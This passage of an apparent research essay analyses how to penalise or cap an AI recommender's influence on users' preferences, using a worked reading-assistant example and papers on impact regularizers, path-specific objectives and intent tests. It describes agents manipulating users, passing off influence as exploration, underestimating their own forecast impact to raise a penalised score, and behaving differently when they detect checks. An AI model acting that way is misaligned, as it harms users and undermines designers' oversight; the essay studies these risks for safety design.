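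The third premise is that worthwhile probes still happen. At λ = 6 this is true on average, since the plan that includes the probe scores 2 points more after the penalty than eleven weeks of the familiar feed. But the average hides a difference between users. A resilient user gains 23 points (30 from ten better weeks, less 7 for the probe week). An impressionable user loses 19 points (1 for worse service and 18 as the penalty for a shift of 3 units) and gets nothing in return, because the other ten weeks are the familiar feed with or without the probe. The penalty counts the influence on users but doesn't compensate them for it. A designer who objects to this trade-off needs to limit the influence on each user, or get the user's agreement, as well as applying the penalty.

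### When the agent chooses to stay ignorant

Full charging can leave the agent permanently ignorant, which is the most direct objection to it. At λ = 8, each resilient user gets a feed worth 5 instead of 8 for eleven weeks, a loss of 33 that the assistant could have avoided if it had known their type from the start. Krueger and colleagues describe the same outcome in their setting. If each query reduces the reward by enough, the best policy may be never to ask and to choose whatever looks best given the agent's initial beliefs.

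If λ = 8 correctly expresses how bad a unit of shift is, the assistant is right to skip a probe that would lose 17 and gain 15, even though resilient users get a slightly duller feed. So the objection succeeds only if the designer has set λ too high or the assistant has undervalued the information.

An agent may undervalue information. Krueger and colleagues note that a single observation usually doesn't change which option looks best, so an agent that considers one observation at a time assigns it little or no value and stops observing too soon. Suppose the assistant needed four mild weeks to learn a user's type, and no single week could change its choice of feed. If it assessed each week separately, it would never begin, so it would have to assess the four weeks together, which takes much more computation. Krueger and colleagues find exact planning prohibitively slow even for the simplest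 version of their problem, and they propose approximations.

An agent may also ignore the benefit to other people. Suppose what the assistant learned from one reader also revealed the type of a second reader with ten weeks remaining. The information would then be worth 30, well above the cost of 17. An assistant that plans for each user separately would still not run the probe. If it did count the second reader's benefit, it would be influencing the first reader partly for someone else's sake, and many users would object to that.

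*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* argues that agents which predict the consequences of their actions in detail are more prone to inaction, because in a sensitive environment they foresee large effects from almost anything they do. People are arguably such an environment. If an agent's forecasts were precise enough to detect the small change in taste caused by any ordinary article, it would be penalised for every recommendation. The paper concludes that the designer should use a measure that separates important effects from trivial ones, rather than limit the agent's predictions, which it needs to avoid harm.

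In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for AI systems whose users can change. They find that each objective either risks causing undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The reading assistant shifts between these two faults as λ changes, and avoids both only within a narrow range of λ values, if at all.

### Setting the penalty weight

Everything so far assumes that the designer knows the right value of λ. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* offers several ways to think about the choice. λ has to convert units of impact into units of reward. It can also express how far the designer distrusts the stated reward, or represent a limit on impact, if it is set so that the penalised agent behaves as it would under that limit. None of these gives a designer a number to use for preference shifts. Carroll and colleagues describe the weighted sum in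 their 2022 objective as a way to hedge over how heavily to penalise a preference shift.

Designers often start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* warns that the range of useful values can be very small, and that lowering λ by a fixed step may take the agent straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. In the reading example, a designer who starts at λ = 8 sees the assistant give everyone the familiar feed. If the next value is 5, the assistant gives everyone the varied feed, and each impressionable user shifts by a unit every week. The designer has skipped all the values at which the assistant would probe and then treat the two types differently.

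Experiments in SafeLife, an early test environment, gave some evidence of this difficulty. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) trained agents to build or remove patterns on a grid where patterns also evolve by themselves under the rules of Conway's Game of Life. The agents received a penalty of λ for every cell that differed from its starting state, apart from the cells they were supposed to change. On still patterns, a λ of 1.0 seemed a good compromise, although the agents still did considerable damage. Agents with larger penalties tended towards inaction and never completed their tasks. Wainwright and Eckersley concluded that no single penalty was clearly best.

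Increasing λ didn't always make the agents safer either. Where patterns kept changing at random, the penalty made agents destroy newly generated cells to return the grid towards its starting state. In a navigation task, even fairly mild penalties almost completely prevented agents from finding the exit, without improving their safety scores. These were small networks from 2019, and the penalty used a crude starting-state baseline, so the results are weak evidence of what current systems can do. But they show that a designer cannot correct a badly chosen measure by adjusting its weight.

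Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, derive a penalty weight from a model instead of choosing it by trial and error. Their assistant does not know its true objective, and at each step there is a fixed probability p that the human reveals it. Until then, the assistant should pursue the average of the possible objectives while remaining able to pursue whichever one the human reveals. They prove that it can do this by maximising

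average reward − p/(1 − p) × loss of future value,

where the loss is measured against a policy such as doing nothing. If the human has a 10% chance of revealing the objective at each step, the weight is 1/9. At 50% it is 1. The sooner the assistant expects to learn the objective, the more weight it gives to keeping its options open.

This weight does not carry over directly to preference shifts. The loss in the formula is already in units of reward, but a shift in someone's tastes has no natural unit. Turner and colleagues also assume that the true objective is fixed regardless of what the assistant does, and that the assistant cannot learn it before the human reveals it, which rules out probes. Their result does show that a principled choice of weight requires a model of the harm the penalty is supposed to prevent. Without one, a designer should at least try a range of values and see where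 the agent's behaviour changes.

### Relying on the agent's own forecast

Even with the right λ, full charging depends on a forecast, because the agent is charged for the shift it expects. Suppose the assistant expects the probe to shift users by 1.5 units on average, when the true figure is 2. It calculates a total of 1 + 8 × 1.5 = 13, which is less than 15, so it probes even though the true total is 17.

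If the assistant underestimates every shift by the same proportion, the effect is the same as lowering λ. When λ is 8, an underestimate of a quarter makes it effectively 6, which is in the range where the assistant probes. An underestimate of a third makes it effectively 5.3, and the assistant then shows everyone the varied feed without probing. Overestimates make the assistant more cautious than the designer intended.

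Shen and colleagues tested how well language models forecast such changes. Four models read each transcript, together with the participant's initial rating, and predicted the final rating. In some runs, the models also saw the participant's demographic details and personality scores, but these didn't consistently help. Across all runs, the correlation between predicted and actual shifts ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. The table gives the results without the extra details.

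| Model | Correlation with actual shift | Average error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 1.3 too low |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 2.1 too high |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 2.8 too high |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 0.1 too low, not significant |

Only GPT-4o tended to underestimate influence. Gemini and Llama predicted too much movement, and DeepSeek showed no clear bias. These average errors are small compared with the average movement, which was about 16 points regardless of direction.

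The errors for individual people were much larger. The root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was between 20 and 22 points. The shifts had a standard deviation of about 22, so predicting the same average shift for everybody would have done about as well. These individual errors partly cancel when a designer estimates the total influence on a large group, where a small average bias may also be tolerable, but they don't cancel when an assistant decides whether to probe one particular person.

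Forecasting the effect of a probe is also harder than the task in this study. The models could read the whole conversation before predicting its effect, while an agent deciding whether to probe has to predict the effect beforehand. The study measured beliefs immediately after the conversation, so it cannot show whether anyone could forecast lasting shifts. The forecasts were least accurate for personalised conversations with a beneficial hidden aim, where correlations were only 0.18 to 0.34. A well-meant probe tailored to the user is closer to this condition than to crude manipulation. All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, though, and newer ones may do better.

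A more troubling possibility is that the agent underestimates the shifts it will cause because a lower forecast raises its penalised score. *Low impact agency* considers letting an agent estimate its own impact, but assumes that the agent does not tamper with its model of the world. That assumption is doubtful if the training that rewards a high penalised score also shapes the forecast. The designer can reduce this risk by training the forecaster separately and checking its predictions against what users later report.

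Another safeguard is to charge the probe for the largest shift it might cause instead of the average shift. The largest is 3 units, so the total charge rises to 1 + 8 × 3 = 25, and the assistant will not run the probe unless at least 17 weeks follow. Even if the assistant made the error described above and underestimated the largest shift by a quarter, it would still calculate a charge of 19 and would not probe.

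Worst-case charging is not always the more cautious rule, however. If the designer applies it to ordinary weeks too, the assistant must treat every unknown user as impressionable, which makes learning a user's type more valuable. At λ = 4, an assistant charged for the expected shift shows everyone the varied feed and does not probe. An assistant charged for the worst case would not show unknown users the varied feed, because the charge would be too high. Knowing the type would then be worth 15, more than the 1 + 4 × 3 = 13 it would lose by probing, so it would probe. This rule lowers the band of λ in which the assistant probes to between about 1.3 and 4.7.

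### Setting a price or setting a cap

A designer can limit the agent's total influence, rather than penalise each unit of it, and let the agent do whatever is most useful within that limit. Kanwal and Tran's bounded-influence constraint is one such limit. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for limits over fixed penalties wherever a requirement on a deep learning system is non-negotiable. A penalty weight sets how much the requirement counts relative to the task, but it does not set the level the system will reach. To hit a particular level, the designer has to guess a weight, train the system, check the result and try again. In one of the paper's examples, where half of a network's parameters had to be removed, finding a suitable weight took seven training runs.

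They also show that some solutions can't be reached with any fixed weight. If influence and usefulness trade off along a smooth curve with steadily diminishing returns, each point on the curve is the best choice for some weight. If the curve has a dent, no weight leads the agent to the points inside it, but a limit on influence can.

The reading example has such dents. As λ varies, the assistant chooses among only three plans, with average shifts of 0, 2 and 5.5 units, so no λ will make it aim for an average of 1 unit. The table shows what the assistant does when it maximises only the worth of the content, subject to a cap on the average total shift.

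| Cap on average shift | Best plan over eleven weeks | Worth of the content |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Familiar feed throughout | 55 |
| 1 | Varied feed for two weeks, familiar feed for nine | 61 |
| 2 | Probe, then a feed by type | 69 |
| 3 | Varied feed for six weeks, familiar feed for five | 73 |
| 5.5 | Varied feed throughout | 88 |

Under a cap, too, the assistant probes only in a middle range. A cap below 2 units rules out the probe. At 2 units the assistant runs it, because four weeks of the varied feed would use the same amount of influence and bring the total to only 67. At 3 units it stops probing, because showing everyone the varied feed for six weeks now gives a higher total. In this case, a looser cap therefore leads to less learning and to untargeted influence on impressionable users.

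How long the assistant will serve a user matters less under a cap on influence than under a fixed penalty per unit. With a fixed penalty, a long enough future makes almost any informative probe worthwhile, and nothing limits how much influence the assistant causes in total. A cap on average influence below 2 units forbids this probe even if the assistant will serve the user for twenty years. If the cap applies to each user instead, any limit below 3 units rules the probe out for everyone, because the assistant cannot tell in advance who would shift that far.

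A penalty on each unit of influence steers the assistant towards gentle probes better than a cap does. Suppose the assistant had a second probe that revealed the type just as reliably, was worth 3 instead of 4, and shifted users by 1 unit on average instead of 2. At λ = 8, the total loss from this probe would be 2 + 8 = 10, less than the 15 it gains, so the assistant would run it instead of the harsher one. Under a cap that allowed either probe, the assistant would choose the harsher one because its content is worth one point more. A cap gives the assistant a reason to use less influence on a probe only when it can use the remaining allowance elsewhere.

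Ramirez and colleagues value caps partly because people can check them. A statement that no user shifts by more than 2 units is either true or false, and raising the limit to 3 is a visible decision. Lowering λ from 8 to 6 can look like routine tuning, although in the reading example it is enough to make the agent start probing. They accept that penalties may suit goals that are preferences instead of firm requirements, and that a system which meets a limit on its training data may break it on new data. A cap on influence also relies on forecasts, so an assistant that underestimates its effect on users will exceed the limit without detecting it. A designer can combine a penalty on each unit of shift, which makes the agent prefer gentler probes, with a limit for each user that applies however useful the information is.

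## Charging only influence the agent has a reason to cause

The penalties and caps discussed so far count every preference shift by its size. Some researchers instead consider influence manipulative only if the agent has an incentive or an intention to cause it. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) use this idea to design an objective meant to leave an agent with no reason to influence people's preferences. They distinguish this from making the agent avoid influence or keep preferences constant.

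This defends some probes, but not those that teach the agent how a user changes. When an agent shows someone an unusual kind of article to see how they react, any change in the person's tastes is arguably a side effect. If side effects don't count, the agent can explore without being penalised for them.

### A probe on the four axes of manipulation

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) finds that definitions of manipulation depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. An incentive exists if a behaviour raises the reward the system receives in training. In the reading example, knowing the user's type is worth 15 and probing loses 1 in service, so without a charge for its influence the assistant has an incentive to probe. A system has intent, in the paper's sense, if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects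 some objective. A planned probe meets this condition, unlike a recommendation chosen at random.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. A reader who sees a week of one-sided articles without explanation is unaware in this way. The paper argues that someone who knows about the influence and meaningfully assents to it has been persuaded, not manipulated. Harm is harder to assess. One definition the paper reviews counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off on balance without it. Whether the lasting shift caused by the probe leaves an impressionable reader worse off depends on the content and on contested values.

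The paper also comes close to defending exploration directly. It considers a definition of manipulation that ignores intent and covers any covert, harmful behaviour the system had an incentive to perform. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this definition is too broad because it includes systems that behave this way while following an exploratory policy. Such a system seems to have done so "accidentally", since it does not do so consistently.

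This argument fits random exploration better than planned probing. An assistant that shows every new reader one-sided material for the first week does so consistently and because the results are useful. The argument also concerns which behaviour counts as manipulation, and that doesn't settle what a designer should penalise. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a definition based on effects on people would give little weight to where those effects came from.

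Penalising only motivated influence can also single out the wrong systems. The paper's example is a system that orders maths exercises to help students learn. It would be useless if it didn't act on its incentive to change their beliefs. The penalty would apply in full to this tutor, but not to a careless recommender that made its users more anxious without gaining from it.

### Testing for an incentive

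To apply such a rule, a designer must be able to tell whether an agent has a reason to influence something. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) provides a test based on causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with nodes for the agent's decision, its utility and the other relevant variables, and arrows from causes to effects.

Take some variable X, such as the user's opinions. Suppose the agent follows an optimal policy, except that X alone takes the value it would have had after some other decision d. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

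expected utility with X as d would have left it ≠ expected utility under the policy itself.

An agent has an incentive to influence a variable X when its effect on X matters to its utility, apart from the decision's other effects. A diagram permits such an incentive if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to utility. In a recommender rewarded for clicks, the path exists because the posts affect the user's opinions and the opinions affect the clicks.

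A path in the diagram shows only that the incentive is possible. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Evans and Kasirzadeh, 2021) explains that the agent has a goal of influencing X in a particular way only if that influence also increases its expected reward. If there is no path, the diagram rules the goal out. The test cannot compare the strength of different incentives. It also deliberately ignores side effects, so there is no control incentive if every optimal policy changes a user's opinions but those opinions do not affect utility.

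None of these papers applies the test to probes of a user, but the result follows from the diagram. In the reading example, the value of each feed doesn't depend on the user's preferences, so shifting them doesn't directly increase utility. But suppose the assistant learns the user's type from how far the user's choices move during the probe. The diagram then has a path from the probe to the shift, the observed choices, the later choice of feed, and finally utility. The assistant has a reason to cause the shift because the shift gives it information about the user's type. A proof by Everitt and colleagues about the value of controlling a variable also allows for this, since control can increase utility either directly or by giving the agent more useful information when it decides.

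### Valuing an action as if preferences had followed a default

Farquhar and colleagues use the graph test to design an objective that removes control incentives. They divide the world into a robust state, which the agent may use freely, and a delicate state, which it should not use as a means to an end. A delicate state is subtle, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate action on it can easily cause harm. One of their examples is political beliefs. It may be unethical to rank people's beliefs at all, so writing a better reward function would not solve the problem.

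The path-specific objective scores an action a as follows:

1. The designer chooses a default action and works out how the delicate state would develop after it.
2. The agent imagines taking a and works out the effects on everything else, with its later actions following its current policy.
3. Wherever the delicate state would affect the outcome, the agent uses the course from step 1 instead of the one that a would really produce.
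4. The score is the resulting total reward.

The agent therefore chooses as if its action had no effect on the user's preferences. This cuts every path from the action through the preferences to reward, which removes the control incentive. The designer can estimate the preferences' default course by simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how preferences usually drift, or freezing them at their current value. Taylor (2016) proposed an earlier form of the idea in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, for an AI that pursues reward while ignoring its effect on the program that calculates the reward.

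Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice-cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path would earn 10, but a person is standing in the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. The person's position is the delicate state.

An ordinary agent barges the person aside, takes the short path and earns a reward of 10. An agent with the path-specific objective evaluates every plan as if the person were still on the path. Barging then gains nothing, so this agent takes the long path and earns 1. But if the person has ended up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes that as its starting point and uses the short path.

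The last feature matters for exploration. Farquhar and colleagues also test an agent that takes a random action a tenth of the time. It sometimes barges by accident and then deliberately takes the short path, which raises its average reward from 1 to 1.43. When they subtract 11 for each barge, to approximate what the designer cares about, the average is 0.9. The agent has no incentive to barge, but it still benefits from barging by accident while it explores.

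Their second experiment simulates users who, by assumption, become more interested in whatever topics they see. Three versions of the objective slowed this drift in preferences without meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more, because an accurate recommender keeps showing users the same topics.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with no control incentive may still systematically affect the delicate state as a side effect of pursuing something else. The objective is safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that unmotivated actions are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives random fumbling. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because these already withstand pressure from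 many directions. But they know of no general way to prove stability, and their simulated users were not stable.

This objective also requires path-specific effects that no experiment can identify, except for effects within a single time step. An action may change what a user has read, which then affects later clicks both directly and by changing the user's tastes. To keep the direct effect and remove the effect through tastes, the designer would need the same user to have read the articles but have the tastes of someone who hadn't. A simulation can combine the two, but only under assumptions that nobody can check on real users. The designer must also draw the causal graph, observe at least part of the user's mental state, and decide which parts of it are delicate.

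### What this does to exploration

Farquhar and colleagues do not work out what their objective does to deliberate probes. The following results are derived here from their definition.

If a path-specific objective replaces the manipulation penalty, the reading assistant shows everyone the varied feed, because that feed is worth 8 instead of 5 and the objective doesn't count the shift of 1 unit a week it causes in impressionable users. Over eleven weeks the average shift is 5.5 units, the same as with no penalty. Putting the penalty inside the objective makes no difference if both use the same default, because the agent then calculates each shift as if preferences had followed the default, and always gets zero.

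Suppose the designer gives the assistant a reason to learn by keeping a fixed charge of 8 points for each week the assistant shows the varied feed to an impressionable user. This charge depends on the user's type and the chosen feed, so it applies whatever preferences the assistant imagines. Knowing the type is again worth 15 points over ten weeks. The designer doesn't charge for the probe and evaluates it with the path-specific objective, using the familiar feed as the default.

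If the probe reveals the user's type only through the shift it causes, the assistant must now evaluate the probe as if it caused no shift. Resilient and impressionable users would then react identically, so the assistant expects to learn nothing and to choose the familiar feed in every later week. Cutting the path that would let it profit from changed preferences therefore also prevents it from learning from them. The probe scores 4 + 50 = 54, while the familiar feed throughout scores 55, so the assistant doesn't probe.

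The assistant would reject the probe even if it moved users by only a hundredth of a unit, or if knowing the type were worth 1,000, so its objection is not that the probe is too harmful. The same holds in Dean and Morgenstern's model, where only a shift can reveal how impressionable a user is, and a path-specific agent would place no value on learning this.

The agent still values any probe that reveals a user's type without relying on a new shift in preferences. Suppose an assistant doesn't know whether someone prefers long or short articles, and offers one of each. The reader's choice reflects a taste they would also have had under the default, so the agent expects to learn from it. If such a probe involved the same loss of service, the assistant would score it at 4 + 65 = 69 and run it.

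However, the objective also allows probes that cause large shifts, as long as the assistant can get the information without the shift. Suppose a user's reactions to the first one-sided article reveal the type before any shift, and the rest of the week then moves impressionable users by 3 units. The assistant again expects 69. It ignores the shift because it doesn't need the shift to learn the type, although the effect on the user is the same as before.

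The rule also doesn't charge for influence caused by random exploration. If the assistant picks at random among the three kinds of content in a tenth of its weeks, about 31% of users will see the one-sided content at least once in eleven weeks. As in the barging example, the assistant can then use whatever it learns. The incentive to influence users may also return when the company tunes the system. Carroll and colleagues note that repeated retraining and tuning can push even a system with short-term goals towards long-term manipulation that raises profits. A company that sets the amount of random exploration to maximise earnings could end up running many probes that the agent would never have planned.

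Even the conclusion that a path-specific agent won't plan such a probe assumes that the agent can correctly predict how the user would behave without its influence. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) gives an example where this assumption fails. A game company's AI matches new players with stronger opponents. A player who loses to someone with an expensive mace learns how to use a mace, but also comes to overrate it and buys one. The designers tell the AI to predict purchases as if the player's ranking of the weapons had not changed. But in the AI's data, knowledge of maces and a high opinion of them always appear together. The AI can therefore learn to predict purchases from the knowledge alone and continue to promote the mace as it would under its original objective.

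The same thing could happen with a probe. In all the assistant's data, one-sided content has led to informative changes in what people click. If the assistant learns to predict those clicks directly from the content it shows, instructing it to imagine that preferences haven't shifted makes no difference. It again expects to learn the user's type, scores the probe at 69 and runs it.

### When the shift is the means

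The case for not charging side effects resembles the doctrine of double effect in moral philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, this principle sometimes permits causing a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing something good, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. In the usual example, one bomber attacks a military target knowing that nearby civilians will die, while another kills civilians to demoralise the enemy.

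The doctrine is too strict about side effects to support the defence of probes. It permits an unintended harm only if the good is great enough to justify it, and plausible versions also require the agent to look for less harmful alternatives. Even a probe that shifted users only as a side effect would have to meet both conditions, so a designer who takes the doctrine seriously would need to measure the shift and count it in some way.

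When an agent probes how a user's preferences change, the shift it causes isn't a side effect. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives a precise test for intention. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good once it was guaranteed to produce that outcome too. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He intends to get the money, because he wouldn't want the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway. But he would still want the fire if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

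Suppose the familiar feed were guaranteed to produce the same shifts as the one-sided probe. The assistant could then learn the user's type from those shifts and also provide a better first week, for a total of 5 + 65 = 70 instead of 69. It would have no reason to prefer the probe, so by this test it intends the shift. But if the assistant shows the varied feed because it is worth 8, the resulting shift is a side effect, since guaranteeing the same shift from the familiar feed would not make the familiar feed any better.

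One could reply that the assistant needs only the record of clicks that the shift produces, not the shift itself. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, discuss Jonathan Bennett's version, in which a bomber who wants to demoralise the enemy needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war ends. Under the test from Ward and colleagues, the assistant still intends both the shift and the record, because guaranteeing the shift also guarantees the record that follows from it.

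Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, avoids the problem in another way. On Quinn's version, the doctrine counts against directly intending to affect someone in a way that will harm them, even if the harm itself is unintended. Doing so treats the victim as available for one's purposes. In a well-known case from this debate, which comes close to probing, doctors deliberately leave some patients untreated to learn more about a new disease. The reading assistant similarly shows readers a week of one-sided content to learn from them, and impressionable readers gain nothing from what it learns.

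Fischer and colleagues object that Quinn's version of the doctrine covers too much. In their example, Jack tells Sam a small lie to get him out of the library, and a drunk driver kills Sam on the way to the coffeehouse. Jack used Sam for his own purposes and harm followed, but the doctrine isn't meant to condemn agents like him. They argue that narrowing the definition to exclude Jack brings back the problem of closeness. An assistant that asks a misleading question and happens to upset someone would raise the same difficulty.

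A further problem with charging only for intended influence is that the charge can miss lasting effects. Suppose the assistant has learned the user's type by the end of the probe week. It has no use for the shift after that, so the shift's persistence in impressionable users is a side effect by the Ward test. The rule would charge for the shift during the week but not for its persistence, which may be the worse part for the user.

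Quinn's version suggests a compromise, because it allows using people as a means but requires a greater benefit to justify it. A penalty could reflect this by weighting shifts that serve as means more heavily than side effects. In the reading example, though, this would lead to more influence. With a weight of 8 for means and 4 for side effects, the varied feed is worth 6 on average to an assistant that doesn't know the user's type, after the penalty for side effects. Knowing the type would add only 0.5 a week, or 5 in total. Probing to learn it would lose the assistant 18, because the probe's content is worth 4 instead of 6 and the shift incurs a penalty of 16. The assistant therefore shows everyone the varied feed, which shifts users by 5.5 units on average over eleven weeks, compared with 2 if it had probed.

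### Influence relabelled as exploration

Exempting any action whose stated purpose is to learn would avoid these difficulties, but it would also reward an agent for passing off influence as learning. That reward can be large, as a small change to the reading example shows.

Suppose users with a lasting shift are worth 2 points more a week to the assistant, perhaps because they click more. Half of the users are impressionable, so the average gain over ten weeks is 10 points per user. The assistant runs a "probe" that causes the usual shifts but reveals nothing about anyone. The probe loses 1 point through worse service, so with the exemption the assistant's net gain is 9 points. This probe can't be distinguished from the real one by its content or its effect on users.

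The table compares three one-week probes. Each probe reduces service by 1, shifts users by 2 units on average and leaves the charge on ordinary feeds in place. The figures show the assistant's gain or loss compared with showing the familiar feed throughout, with λ = 8 for full charging.

| Rule for the probe | Learns the type from the shift | Learns the type before the shift | Learns nothing, but shifted users are worth more |
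|---|---|---|---|
| Full charging | −2 | −2 | −7 |
| Exempt if the stated purpose is learning | +14 | +14 | +9 |
| Path-specific objective | −1 | +14 | −1 |

The path-specific objective removes the gain from changed preferences, whatever purpose the agent states. It therefore stops both the false probe and the real probe that learns from the shift, since the assistant gains from each only by changing the user. Full charging stops all three here, but a large enough gain from shifted users would outweigh the charge. If each shifted user were worth 4 points more a week, the false probe would gain 20 points and lose 17 in total.

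A designer could test for the agent's real purpose instead of accepting the stated one. Ward and colleagues propose inferring intention by guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the agent changes its behaviour. When a user asked GPT-4 whether to chew aspirin during a suspected heart attack, it told the user to call for emergency help. When it was told that an ambulance was already on the way, it answered the question. By their test, GPT-4 had intended to get help to the user.

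To check why an assistant probes, the designer could tell it the user's type in advance. An assistant that probes only to learn would stop, because it would lose a point and learn nothing new. One that gains from the shift would keep probing users it knows to be impressionable, because it would lose 1 point but gain 20 from each. The designer can run this check only where the type is already known, as in a simulation.

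The check can also give the wrong answer. In another of the researchers' trials, GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the check implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. A more natural explanation is that the added sentence made the request look dangerous. An assistant that stops probing when it receives the user's type might likewise be reacting to something else in the message, such as a sign that someone is checking its behaviour.

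## Exempting probes whose effects wear off

A designer could base the penalty on how long a shift lasts rather than why the agent caused it. If a week of unusual articles changes what someone wants for a few days and their old tastes then return, perhaps the agent should receive no penalty. The penalty would apply only to the part of a shift that does not fade after the probe ends.

### Three meanings of reversible

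Research on side effects has an exact definition of reversibility, although it was written for vases and boxes. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* defines the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γ^N that any policy of the agent achieves,

where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. At γ = 1, R is the agent's best chance of ever getting back to y. At γ = 0.9, a state that the agent can certainly reach in one step scores 0.9, and one that takes ten steps scores about 0.35.

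For a probe, let x be the user's preferences afterwards and y the preferences the user would have had under the baseline. The definition then covers only what the agent could do. By changing whose actions the formula considers, we get three different meanings of "reversible":

- The preference returns by itself: the user gets from x to y while the agent does nothing.
- The agent can push it back: something the agent could do would take the user from x to y.
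- The user can undo it: something the user could do, such as resetting the feed, would take them from x to y.

A craving for a new television series usually passes by itself, but a suspicion about a neighbour may never do so, though an assistant could perhaps argue the person out of it. To undo a shift, users have to notice it and still want their old preferences back. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed moral scenarios with two chatbots, one of which was secretly instructed to change their judgements. Participants rated the two about equally likeable and convincing, which is indirect evidence that they hadn't noticed the attempt.

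The agent's ability to push a preference back is a poor reason to exempt a probe. The more persuasive an agent is, the more shifts it can reverse, so the exemption would grow with its power over the user. Later measures of side effects share this problem. Relative reachability measures how much less easily the agent can reach states than it could from the baseline, averaged across all states. It ignores gains, so a probe that made a reader easier to steer in every direction would not be penalised. Attainable utility preservation, which *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* describes as a generalisation, penalises changes in the agent's ability to pursue a range of goals. It would detect that the reader had become easier to steer, but it still measures the agent's options, not the user's.

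An exemption should depend on how much of the shift actually remains, not on whether it could fade. In the conspiracy example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob's conversion is fully reversible because it would end as soon as the AI stopped showing him the content. At γ = 1, a penalty based on reachability would therefore be zero throughout, even though the AI never stops and Bob stays converted.

### A charge for what remains

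The simplest such rule measures the user once, after a waiting period of W weeks:

charge = λ × expected distance between the user's preferences W weeks after the probe and those under the baseline at the same date.

The window W has to be long enough for temporary shifts to fade, but short enough that the designer can still contact the user and the charge still affects the agent's plans. Its length matters as much as λ. Suppose a probe shifts someone by 4 units and half of the remaining shift fades each week. At λ = 8, the charge is 32 with no window, 16 with a one-week window and 2 with a four-week window.

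A single measurement ignores everything that happens before it and after it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* avoids this by giving weight to every later moment, with less weight on distant ones. Adapted to preferences, its weighting gives

charge = λ × (1 − γ) × (s₀ + γs₁ + γ²s₂ + …),

where s₀ is the expected shift at the end of the probe and s₁, s₂ and so on are the shifts one week later, two weeks later and onwards. With γ = 0.9, the agent pays in full for a permanent shift and a tenth for one that has gone within a week. Moving γ closer to 1 has the effect of lengthening the window.

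Both formulas need an assumption about what the agent does after the probe. Side-effects researchers often assume that it does nothing. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* objects that this treats an agent that jumps as if it could not prepare to land, and suggests assuming that the agent follows its own policy instead. Neither assumption works in Bob's case if the designer compares showing him the content now with not showing it now, and assumes the same later behaviour in each case. If the AI does nothing afterwards, Bob recovers either way. If it continues its usual policy, he is converted by the next step either way. Both assumptions therefore give a lasting shift of zero, while Bob remains a conspiracy theorist. The designer has to compare the AI's real behaviour with a baseline in which it never shows him the content.

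In the reading example, a one-week window is enough, because by then the resilient user's shift of 1 unit has gone and the impressionable user's 3 units remain. The average lasting shift is therefore 1.5 units, and the charge is 12. Adding the lost service of 1 gives a total of 13, which is less than the 15 the assistant gains from ten weeks of knowing the user's type, so it probes. Under full charging, the total was 17, and probing was worthwhile only if at least twelve weeks followed. Now nine weeks are enough. If the charge on ordinary feeds stays the same, the range of λ at which the assistant probes widens from 5.4–7 to about 4.8–9.3.

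The exemption applies only to resilient users, on whom the probe has no lasting effect. But the assistant can't tell resilient users from impressionable ones beforehand, so lowering the penalty for resilient users leads it to probe everyone. Each impressionable user is then permanently shifted by 3 units, whereas under the full penalty at the same λ, the assistant would not have probed them.

If the assistant wrongly believes that every shift from the probe fades, it expects to lose only the 1 point of service. Knowing the type is worth 1.5 points a week, so it will probe even if only one ordinary week follows. The true total in that case is still 13.

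### Forecasting the fade or waiting to measure it

An assistant could easily misjudge whether a shift in a user's preferences will fade, because that is part of the preference dynamics the probe is meant to reveal. In the example, whether the shift fades is one of the main differences between the two types of user. Nobody knows before the probe whether a particular user qualifies for the exemption, so the designer must either apply it based on a forecast or wait and measure the user's preferences later.

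If the forecast is accurate and the agent plans far enough ahead, both methods lead to the same decision. Forecasting gives a penalty of 12, and measurement gives a penalty of 24 for half of the users and none for the other half, which also averages 12. The incentives differ when the forecast can be wrong.

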